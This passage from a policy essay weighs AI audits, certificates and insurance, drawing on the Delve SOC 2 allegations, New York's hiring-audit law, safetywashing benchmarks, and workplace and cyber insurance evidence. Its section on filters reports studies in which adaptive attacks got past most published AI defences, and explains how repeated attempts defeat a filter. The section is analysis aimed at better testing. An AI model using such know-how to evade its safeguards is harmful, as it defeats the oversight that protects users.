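|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The vendor | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The vendor | The company | The company |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | Engineers repeat 20% of readings | AIUC reviews the report and runs the technical tests itself | An accreditation service assesses accredited certifiers | Other accountants review a sample of engagements |
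| Is there a bonus for accuracy? | Yes, in the second year | None announced | No | No |
| Does the law require the audit? | Yes | No | Generally no | No |

AIUC-1 comes closest on measurement because a vendor cannot choose a lenient firm to run the technical tests, though it can still choose who examines its controls. The last row also matters because a plant in Gujarat could not legally skip the audit to avoid a strict auditor, while an AI vendor can skip it or choose an easier certificate.

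### What happened at Delve

SOC 2 auditors are subject to professional rules on independence and to review by other accountants. In 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that Delve had evaded both.

Delve sold software that helped companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits, and it promised to use AI to make customers compliant in days. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

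In March, DeepDelver (2026) alleged in the post *Delve* that the company Delve supplied invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before they had examined anything. Audit firms then allegedly approved the reports without real checks. DeepDelver claimed to work for one of Delve's customers and to have investigated with people from others, after an email told hundreds of customers that their audit reports had leaked through a public spreadsheet. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and even shared a typing error.

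The pricing DeepDelver describes resembles that of the audit market in Gujarat. Delve allegedly asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added certification to another security standard and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the customer received a vulnerability scan but never the full test.

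Delve denied wrongdoing. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Particle's *Y Combinator Drops Delve After Allegations Over Open-Source Code and Compliance Claims* reports that Delve's founders also said a malicious actor had bought access to the service and taken company data.

Templates could explain identical descriptions of the SOC 2 criteria, but they would not justify identical examinations. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) says an engagement breaches professional standards if it is not designed around the client's own risks, and lists identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures as signs of this. The article doesn't mention Delve. To settle the dispute, an investigator would need the auditors' working papers as well as the finished reports.

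Several groups have acted without establishing whether the allegations are true:

- **Investors.** The start-up accelerator Y Combinator asked Delve to leave. DeepDelver had also accused Delve of passing off another company's open-source software as its own, so this decision does not tell us what Y Combinator thought of the audits. Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment, briefly removed references to it from its website and then restored a blog post.
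- **Customers.** Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced that they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.
- **Accountants.** The AICPA said it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it did not name, and would act against members who had broken its rules. It also told peer reviewers to look for SOC 2 reports that seem copied.
- **Courts.** WeMoral reports that a class action followed, but no court seems to have ruled on the allegations.

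Some commentary goes further than the evidence. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* treats the alleged fraud as established and connects it to a data breach at the AI company Mercor, while advertising a discount on software from Drata, which also sells compliance tools. The law firm Jackson Lewis was more careful. In *The Delve Scandal*, published on Mondaq, it noted that Delve disputed aspects of the claims, and it suspected that such practices were not the norm.

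Companies that relied on Delve could suffer regardless of what the courts decide about Delve. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that they may be liable if their certifications were flawed. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, at least one public company reportedly told investors in official filings that it had passed a SOC 2 audit, based on a Delve report.

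The case also shows that the company under audit may not be the auditor's most important customer. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients went through one of two audit firms over six months. If one software company had introduced all 40 clients in the illustrative example, an honest report that upset that company could cost the auditor $400,000 a year instead of $10,000. The auditor could then expect to gain from overlooking a fault if the chance of discovery was below 20%, compared with 0.5% before.

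In February, before DeepDelver's post, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘Fast and Easy’ Threaten SOC Credibility* (2026) had already warned about conflicts of interest when software companies refer clients to auditors. In April, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) listed contract terms that can compromise an auditor, such as those that let the software company set a deadline, sit in on the auditor's discussions with clients, or include the audit in a package price. The accountants' code requires the auditor to set the fee. A bank that receives a SOC 2 report could therefore ask the vendor to say who introduced the auditor and who set the price.

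### AIUC's several roles

According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zack Korman has argued that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step because it writes the standard, runs the tests and sells the insurance. For example, AIUC sets the pass mark, and a lower one would bring in more certificate fees and insurance customers.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money directly. If so, AIUC differs from the credit rating agencies, which did not have to compensate investors every time a highly rated bond failed. But this argument depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Its policies come from partner insurers, and a company that sells insurance on behalf of other insurers often earns a commission while those insurers pay most or all of the claims. AIUC does not seem to have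 published its commission or its share of the losses.

The example of the invented vendor shows why the share matters. Suppose AIUC wrongly certified an agent that had not improved, and the insurer believed the audit had halved the error rate. Under the premium formula, the insurer would charge $180,000, but expected losses would be $270,000, so the policy would lose an average of $90,000 a year. If AIUC earned a 15% commission on the premium, it would receive $27,000.

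| AIUC's share of the policy's loss | Commission | Expected loss for AIUC | Result for AIUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $27,000 | $0 | $27,000 gain |
| 10% | $27,000 | $9,000 | $18,000 gain |
| 30% | $27,000 | $27,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $27,000 | $45,000 | $18,000 loss |

On these illustrative figures, AIUC would lose money on the mistake only if it bore more than 30% of the loss. The table leaves out the certificate fee, which would raise that threshold.

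Partner insurers could discipline AIUC even if it bore no losses. They might pay part of its commission only when claims stay low, or stop backing its policies after a year of high claims. This would work more slowly than a direct share of the losses, because claims data arrive late.

The founders' reply also applies only to companies that buy the insurance. If a vendor gets the certificate but no policy, AIUC loses no money when the vendor's agent makes mistakes, though AIUC's reputation might suffer. The same is true of mistakes that never lead to a claim, such as small overcharges that customers do not notice.

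Combining the roles has some advantages, because the company that pays claims can learn which tests predicted them and change the standard accordingly. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing how much of each loss it bears, how many applicants fail, and how often the agents it certifies lead to claims.

### Ways to make auditors more independent

The most direct remedy is for somebody other than the vendor to choose the auditor. AIUC, for instance, could assign one at random from its accredited firms and charge every vendor of a given size the same fee. This would stop vendors from shopping for a lenient auditor, but some might switch to an easier certificate. It would therefore work best if large buyers or the law required the stricter one. New auditors also have to learn each client's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where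 that is expensive.

Public accreditation screens out firms without the right skills, but by itself it does not show that a firm's later audits are honest. The auditors in Gujarat had certificates from the regulator. In *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, Pearlman points out that a new American accounting firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it joins the programme. Until then, the firm can truthfully advertise that it is enrolled, though nobody has reviewed its work. Pearlman, who works for a company that sells vendor risk software, adds that the same people could later start again under a new firm.

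Rechecking an auditor's work makes dishonesty riskier. Suppose someone repeated a random 20% of the 40-client auditor's work, and each recheck had a one-in-four chance of exposing an overlooked fault. The chance of discovery would be 5%, ten times the level at which overlooking the fault stops being profitable. An agent is easier to recheck than a factory, because the second tester can often reach it online without travelling or announcing a visit.

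But the recheck has to cover something a second tester can measure reliably. Suppose an auditor invents a clean result for 5,000 conversations with an agent that makes a costly error in one in 20,000 conversations. An honest repeat of the test would also find no errors about 78% of the time, so the fraud would usually go unnoticed. A second tester is much more likely to catch an auditor who falsely reported that the refund cap worked. The tester should also check the agent soon after the audit, before there is an update that the auditor could plausibly blame for a different result.

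Peer reviewers of SOC 2 audits now have instructions for firms whose timetables look unreasonable or that show other warning signs. The reviewer may select several engagements, often about five, and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's. This should catch copied reports, but may not catch an auditor who invents different evidence for each client. The AICPA also wants stronger rules on evidence and risk assessment. It issued the main draft on 26 February, before the accusations against Delve, and had not adopted a final version by 22 August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

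Publishing audit reports would let outsiders make these comparisons. In the Delve case, people noticed the similarities only after hundreds of confidential reports leaked. But full publication could show attackers where an agent is weak and give claimants material for lawsuits. A registry could instead keep the reports private, compare them automatically and publish each auditor's failure rate. Somebody would still have to act on the results. Gujarat's regulator received every audit report but thought them too unreliable to use.

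Auditors would also be more careful if they had to pay for losses they should have prevented, but American law makes this difficult. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for negligence over a report the firm had prepared for someone else, because accountants might otherwise face unlimited claims from strangers. Some states now make it easier for people outside the contract to sue. The bank could avoid the uncertainty by asking the auditor to accept liability to it in writing, up to a fixed amount. An auditor with profits of $400,000 a year would probably need insurance to make that promise worth much.

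Finally, the insurer could hire the auditor. An insurer that accepts a falsely favourable report may charge too low a premium and pay too many claims, so it has a better reason than the vendor to want the truth. In Bauer's model, though, insurers left to themselves may buy too little auditing. A bank could ask for both an auditor that answers to the insurer and a minimum set of tests.

### Mandatory insurance instead of hired verifiers

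The same conflict appears in proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Institute for Law & AI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most of these proposals, developers would choose and pay the IVOs that certify them. It favours requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital when they judge how safe a developer is.

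The essay is partly a response to pending legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea, and Connecticut has its pilot.

Supporters of IVOs argue that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They expect private verifiers to know the technology better, and competition to push them to keep their methods current. Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea as "regulatory markets", would have governments license the private regulators and hold them accountable for safety outcomes. An IVO that passed unsafe developers could then lose its licence. Dean Ball,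 who supports a similar system, compares it to bank supervision.

The threat to withdraw a licence partly addresses LawAI's objection, but it works only if officials notice that an IVO has become lax. They may find that difficult if, as supporters say, they understand the technology less well than developers do. Counting incidents would help with common failures, such as wrong refunds, but would come too late for a rare disaster. Competition could also make the problem worse, because a developer may prefer the IVO that asks for less.

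Mandatory insurance would shift the losses from a careless judgement onto the firm that made it. A lax verifier that certified the invented vendor's unimproved agent would keep its fee, while an insurer that charged $180,000 to cover the same agent would lose $90,000 a year on average. The developer could still look for the insurer with the lightest checks, but that insurer would bear the losses from its leniency.

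That incentive weakens for very large losses. If the law required $50 million of cover and an AI system caused $1 billion of damage, the insurer would pay only 5% of the cost. Insurers can also be careless for years before a large claim arrives, as some cyber insurers seem to have been. A mandate would therefore need a high minimum limit and probably some minimum checks.

Legislators could also keep IVOs and change who hires them. The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, so the government could randomly assign each one a licensed IVO and pay the IVOs from a levy on those developers, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Alternatively, each developer's insurer could choose the IVO, which would fit Gregory Allen's proposal for licensed verifiers.

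## Evidence on whether audits and insurance reduce harm

Finding an honest auditor is worthwhile only if auditing reduces the harm that agents cause. Comparing certified vendors with uncertified ones can easily mislead, because vendors that were already careful are more likely to seek a certificate.

### Careful firms seek certificates

Suppose half of all vendors are careful and make 25 costly errors a year, while the other half are careless and make 50. These are the invented vendor's numbers with and without its audit. Suppose also that a certificate changes nothing, but 80% of the careful vendors buy one and only 20% of the careless ones do. Certified vendors would then average 30 errors a year and uncertified ones 45. A certifier could truthfully advertise that its customers make a third fewer errors, although its certificate prevented none of them. (These figures are illustrative.)

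Record-keeping can distort the comparison in the other direction. An audit usually makes a vendor keep better logs, so the vendor notices more of its errors. A careless vendor that makes 50 errors but notices only half of them reports 25, the same number as a careful vendor that makes 25 errors and notices them all.

The best way to deal with selection is to assign firms to the audit system at random, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat. Otherwise, researchers can follow firms before and after certification and compare them with similar firms that stayed uncertified. This works less well if firms seek certificates after an unusually bad year, because their records would probably have improved anyway.

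Because serious incidents are rare, a study would also need a large sample. If 5% of uncertified vendors had a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate, the study would need about 900 vendors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer than 900 vendors probably hold AIUC-1 certification.

No published study appears to link the certification of AI products to fewer incidents. Such a study would be surprising this soon, since AIUC-1 dates from 2025. Certifiers and their customers have so far reported passing tests and winning contracts. Most independent evidence on AI concerns the earlier question of whether audits and tests detect harmful behaviour at all.

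### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for race and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination (the "four-fifths rule"), but the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if it publishes a very low ratio.

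Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants under New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it largely drives or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with an unfavourable audit result also has a reason not to publish it, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the maximum fine of about $547,500 a year. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

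*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected all the published audits it could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An earlier count found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, but the two results are compatible because each audit reports many ratios.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under a less extreme assumption, the figure was still 28%. About one report in six used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, so these audits didn't measure how the tools treat people.

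Pooling can hide discrimination even when the data is good. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. If each group has the same number of applicants for both jobs, the pooled rates are 50% for both groups, although each job has an impact ratio of 0.67. New York lets an auditor use a vendor's combined data from many employers.

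An audit that pools data across jobs can miss adverse impact in individual positions. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Across all jobs, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. But when positions were examined separately, 10.6% of them had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model, and an auditor who looked only at the pooled data would have concluded that it had succeeded.

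An auditor can also miss bias by looking only at the end of a hiring process. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with Barcelona's public employment agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined the steps in between and found five disparities. The ratios for shortlisting were 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

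New York's enforcement was weak as well. The State Comptroller reviewed the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

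New York therefore provides strong evidence that a legal duty to buy an audit can create a market for audits without producing much information, but little evidence on whether a stricter law would reduce discrimination. The pymetrics data end in December 2022, before the law took effect, so they cannot show whether the law changed anything. The employers that published audits may also differ from those that did not.

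### Safety scores that track general ability

Vendors also cite benchmark scores as evidence of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores measure anything distinct from a model's general ability. They combined each model's results on a dozen ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into one score. They then compared how this score and each safety benchmark ranked the models. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

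| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | People like its answers | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |

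For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as closely tied to general ability as a typical ability test. Developers could raise those scores just by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

These scores have some value to a buyer, because the bank benefits if a more capable model makes fewer false statements about fees, whatever the reason. But the bank cannot judge the vendor's own precautions from the score, since a careless vendor that uses the same model can quote the same score. The result in the bottom row is more worrying for a customer-service agent. More capable models were more likely to agree with the user, so they might give in more readily to a customer who insists that the bank owes her a refund. However, the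 models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

Later studies found that safety benchmarks often disagree even when they are meant to measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and found that benchmarks of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One possible reason is that the benchmarks define "bias" or "refusal" differently, in which case several of them could be valid.

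BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, is a clearer failure. In one version, the text supplies the correct answer, and Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between scores on that version and general ability. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. They add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model.

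The results are no better for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety benchmarks on models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify unsafe records of an agent's actions. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch 100% of the unsafe records and be right 52.7% of the time. R-Judge's headline score is the harmonic mean of those two rates, so the program would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower.

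The choice of benchmark also changes which model looks safest. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but the worst score for recognising harmless records in R-Judge, getting 4% right. AgentHarm's score does not separate an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so a weak model can look safe. Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues' first seven models suggested a strong trade-off between the two benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

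*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that a review of 445 papers on benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed consist of single exchanges. The bank's customers can keep arguing for 20 messages, so a single-exchange benchmark would miss an agent that gives in on the fifteenth.

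### Filters and persistent attackers

A runtime filter, unlike a benchmark score, can directly prevent harm. Independent tests suggest that commercial filters stop many ordinary attacks but often fail against an attacker who keeps adjusting their approach.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, including several filters, with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers had usually reported attack success rates near zero. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six filters, including products from Microsoft and Meta, and some of their methods evaded a filter almost every time. Some of Hackett's team work for Mindgard, which sells AI security, so they have an interest in showing that other companies' filters fail.

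Repeated attempts can explain the gap between the developers' and the outsiders' results. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of attempts to get an improper refund, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries once succeeds 5% of the time, but someone who tries 50 times succeeds at least once about 92% of the time. A real attacker also learns from failures, which further raises the chance of success.

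If the bank locked an account after five blocked attempts, the attacker's chance of success would fall to about 23%, provided he could not open more accounts. A refund cap enforced outside the AI model would also limit how much he gains. An auditor should therefore test the filter together with these controls and let the testers adapt their attacks.

### Certificates in older industries

The evidence is better for workplace safety, because companies have held certificates for decades and government agencies count injuries. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those certified to ISO 9001, a quality management standard, with similar companies that were not. Certified companies were more likely to survive, and their sales grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.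 Because ISO 9001 is not mainly about safety, the study is a fairly weak test of whether certification reduces harm.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied the workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001 in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than others, and certification then reduced their injuries and illnesses by roughly a further 20%. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for AI certificates, because it concerns private certifiers paid by their clients. But factory injuries are easier to count than an AI agent's mistakes, and factory machines do not change every few months as agents do.

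Government inspections have had a similar effect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied workplaces that California chose at random for inspection. Injuries at these workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Inspectors could impose fines and order repairs, whereas a vendor that fails an AI audit can usually keep selling.

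The evidence from online security is more mixed. The British government says that organisations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls probably explain part of the difference, but so does selection, since organisations that adopt them may also be more careful in other ways. The figure alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

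Selection can even make certified firms worse than average. Benjamin Edelman (2009) found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked little, and a dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a famous one. Sites certified by BBBOnline, a stricter rival, were more trustworthy than TRUSTe's. An AI certificate that is easy to get could attract the same kind of customer, such as a vendor that has just had an embarrassing failure.

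### Insurers that studied accidents

People who expect insurers to make AI safer often cite three older cases. Insurers helped reduce harm in all three, but they did so in different ways, and the evidence is stronger for some cases than for others.

In the mid-1980s, American anaesthetists faced high malpractice premiums, and their professional society began to study insurers' files on closed claims. Breathing problems caused many of the deaths and brain injuries, and reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the cases they examined. New professional standards soon called for more monitoring. Trout and colleagues say this Closed Claims Project helped cause a sharp fall in deaths and made insurance easier to get.

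The project's contribution is hard to measure, because drugs, equipment and training improved over the same period. A Danish-led trial published by Moller and colleagues in 1993 randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to monitoring with or without a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. The oximeters detected many more cases of low oxygen but did not significantly reduce complications or deaths overall. Deaths from anaesthesia are so rare that even a trial of this size could have missed a real benefit. Still, doctors learned from the claims files which problems to investigate, and AI vendors have no equivalent files.

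The evidence for crash ratings is stronger. American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which buys cars, crashes them and publishes the results. Teoh and Lund (2011) compared its side-impact ratings with real accidents. Drivers of cars rated "good" were about 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars rated "poor", after adjusting for vehicle type and weight. Careful drivers may prefer safer cars, but this matters less here because everyone compared had the same kind of crash. The test therefore seems to measure something that saves lives, and manufacturers have redesigned cars to pass it.

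The institute avoids several problems that AI certifiers have. Manufacturers can't choose a lenient tester or hide a bad rating, and every buyer can see how a car compares with its rivals. An equivalent for AI would buy access to 50 AI customer-service agents, run the same tests on each and publish a ranking, whether or not the vendors agreed.

Underwriters Laboratories is the closest precedent for AIUC's approach. Insurers founded it in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, according to Trout and colleagues. It tested products and wrote standards, which insurers, retailers and building codes came to rely on. This plausibly prevented many fires, but wiring, building codes and fire brigades also improved, and there is no control group. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, so the laboratory's long survival shows that a business paid by the companies whose products it tests can keep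 its reputation, but not how many fires it prevented.

### What cyber insurance shows

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison for AI because software changes quickly and attackers adapt. Riedenstein argues in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (2025) that insurers' worries about cyberattacks helped make multi-factor authentication standard. The article offers no data for this, but it is at least partly plausible because many insurers refused applicants who lacked multi-factor authentication after heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021. Microsoft researchers found in 2023 that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by more than 99% among the accounts they studied.

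But regulators, software companies and large customers asked for it as well as insurers, and some businesses would have adopted it after reading about the attacks. A good study could compare companies whose insurers introduced the requirement in one year with similar companies whose insurers introduced it a year later.

Insurers' loss ratios are a poor substitute for a study of whether insurance reduces harm. A loss ratio is the claims an insurer pays as a share of the premiums it earns. Among the 20 largest American groups selling cyber insurance in 2020, it ranged from about 25% to 114%, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Insurers with low ratios might have made their clients safer, but they could also have picked safer clients, charged more or had a lucky year.

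An insurer can substantially lower its loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims, just by raising prices. An insurer that collects $10 million in premiums and pays $5 million in claims has a loss ratio of 50%. If it raises prices by 25% and keeps the same clients, the ratio falls to 40%, even if those clients suffer as many attacks and claim as much as before. Cyber insurers raised their prices steeply after 2020, so their better results in the following years do not prove that security improved.

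Surveys of businesses have a related problem. In 2018 and 2019, the Criminological Research Institute of Lower Saxony led a survey of 5,000 German companies about cyberattacks and their precautions against them. Researchers can use such a survey to compare insured and uninsured companies, but it records each company only once. If the insured companies have better security, their insurers may have required it, or may have rejected companies with weaker security. If they report more attacks, some may have bought insurance because they had been attacked.

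### Can insurers act as regulators?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). An insurer pays for accidents, sees the details of thousands of claims and can reward precautions with lower premiums. It can also inspect customers, advise them, refuse to cover them, or reject claims from those who broke the policy's safety rules. A government inspector usually has less data and loses no money by making a bad decision.

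Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have little reason to use their power to reduce harm. An insurer that pays for safety research may lose the benefit when competitors copy the results. It can also protect itself more cheaply with an exclusion or a low coverage limit, which does nothing to prevent accidents. Over the long run, fewer accidents can also lower premiums and shrink the insurer's business.

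Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives other examples that sceptics use. Insurers have charged too little to win customers, and have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Similarly, the cyber insurance studies by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that insurers demanded little security and lawyers discouraged written reports.

Both sides think that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but not always. Trout, who works for AIUC but says it did not fund the research, asks when the precautions an insurer brings about outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. For this to happen, Trout argues, something must already be making companies too careless, since otherwise an insurer has little to correct, and the insurer must be able and willing to correct it.

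Suppose the invented vendor bears the full $4,000 cost of each error and would buy the $60,000 audit even without insurance. If it gets insurance and the insurer requires the audit, the vendor still makes 25 errors a year. The requirement has only prevented the extra carelessness that the insurance itself might have caused.

If the vendor bears only $1,000 per error, as in the earlier example, it skips the audit. Liability insurance does not make up for this weak liability, because it pays only what the vendor legally owes. Requiring an audit would save the insurer just $25,000 in claims, so the insurer has no more reason to pay for one than the vendor did.

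Insurance can help much more when the vendor is liable for more than it could pay. Suppose a vendor with $200,000 faces a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million claim, and a $30,000 precaution would halve that chance.

| | Expected yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $30,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor without insurance | $2,000 | No |
| Insurer with a $5 million limit | $50,000 | Yes |

The uninsured vendor can lose only its $200,000, so it has little reason to act, while the insurer would lose the full $5 million. (These figures are also illustrative.) But the vendor has just as little reason to buy the insurance unless the bank or the law requires it.

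### Trout's conditions and AI agents

Trout lists several factors that can make companies careless, and most seem to apply at least partly to vendors of AI agents.

| Cause of carelessness | Does it affect vendors of AI agents? |
|---|---|
| The company could not pay for the harm it might cause | Often, because many are start-ups |
| Competition rewards the wrong things | Yes, because new features win more sales than safeguards that buyers can't see |
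| Buyers know less about the risks than sellers | Yes, as with the bank |
| Companies share a reputation | Partly, since one vendor's scandal can hurt its rivals' sales, while each pays for its own precautions |
| The company is in financial trouble | Sometimes, because a start-up about to run out of money gains little by preventing next year's losses |
| The company expects a government rescue | Rarely for a small vendor, and more plausibly for a major model provider |
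| Managers are overconfident | Probably |

In discussing overconfidence, Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only a fifth of businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Insurers may also be overconfident, since nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in another survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately.

Trout expects insurers to add least to safety when losses are small or fall on the company's own customers, because those customers can complain, demand a better contract or leave. The invented agent's wrong refunds are mostly accidents of this kind. Trout sees much more potential for insurers to reduce harm from catastrophes that hurt strangers, who have no contract with the company and cannot take their business elsewhere.

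Whether insurers reduce harm depends first on the policyholder. A large software company probably knows its product better than the insurer does. A small vendor may have no security team, so an insurer that has seen 200 similar AI agents could teach it something useful. But the small vendor's premium, perhaps $5,000 a year, would not cover many hours of an expert's time. Insurers could therefore afford to give small vendors only cheap help, such as automated tests and a standard list of controls.

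This type of risk mostly makes it harder for insurance to reduce harm. Liability claims can take years to settle, and a vendor that expects a lawsuit may not want to share what went wrong. Insurance can also attract outsiders who exploit it, such as fraudsters who target vendors that can pay large claims. The risk also changes quickly, so precautions that prevented losses last year may not suit newer agents.

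Wrong refunds are common enough that an insurer could learn which controls prevent them, but the vendor and the bank can learn the same thing from their own records. A fault that hits thousands of deployments at once has not happened often enough for anyone to learn much from experience. Such a fault could still be very expensive, since three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer would have to rely on tests and imagined scenarios, or exclude the loss and so lose its reason to prevent it.

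Specialised insurers have better prospects of reducing harm than general ones. AIUC and Armilla test AI agents before arranging cover, while a general insurer whose professional policy happens to include AI may never ask about it. But a specialist that earns mainly commission has less reason to prevent losses. A mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, avoids part of this problem because the policyholders keep the savings when claims fall.

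Competition between insurers may be the biggest obstacle to reducing harm through insurance, because strict insurers can lose customers to lax ones. Trout therefore proposes that the law require developers of the most advanced models to carry catastrophe insurance, in a way that encourages a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual. A monopoly can afford research because no competitor can copy its findings. A monopoly would make less sense for thousands of ordinary vendors, who could suffer from high prices or slow service.

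For those vendors, insurers could share the cost of research and still compete on price. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers form or support an industry body for AI safety research, modeled on the crash-test institute. If that body published its tests and results, a vendor could not escape a bad rating by switching to a less demanding insurer.

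## AI developers and the harms their customers do not pay for

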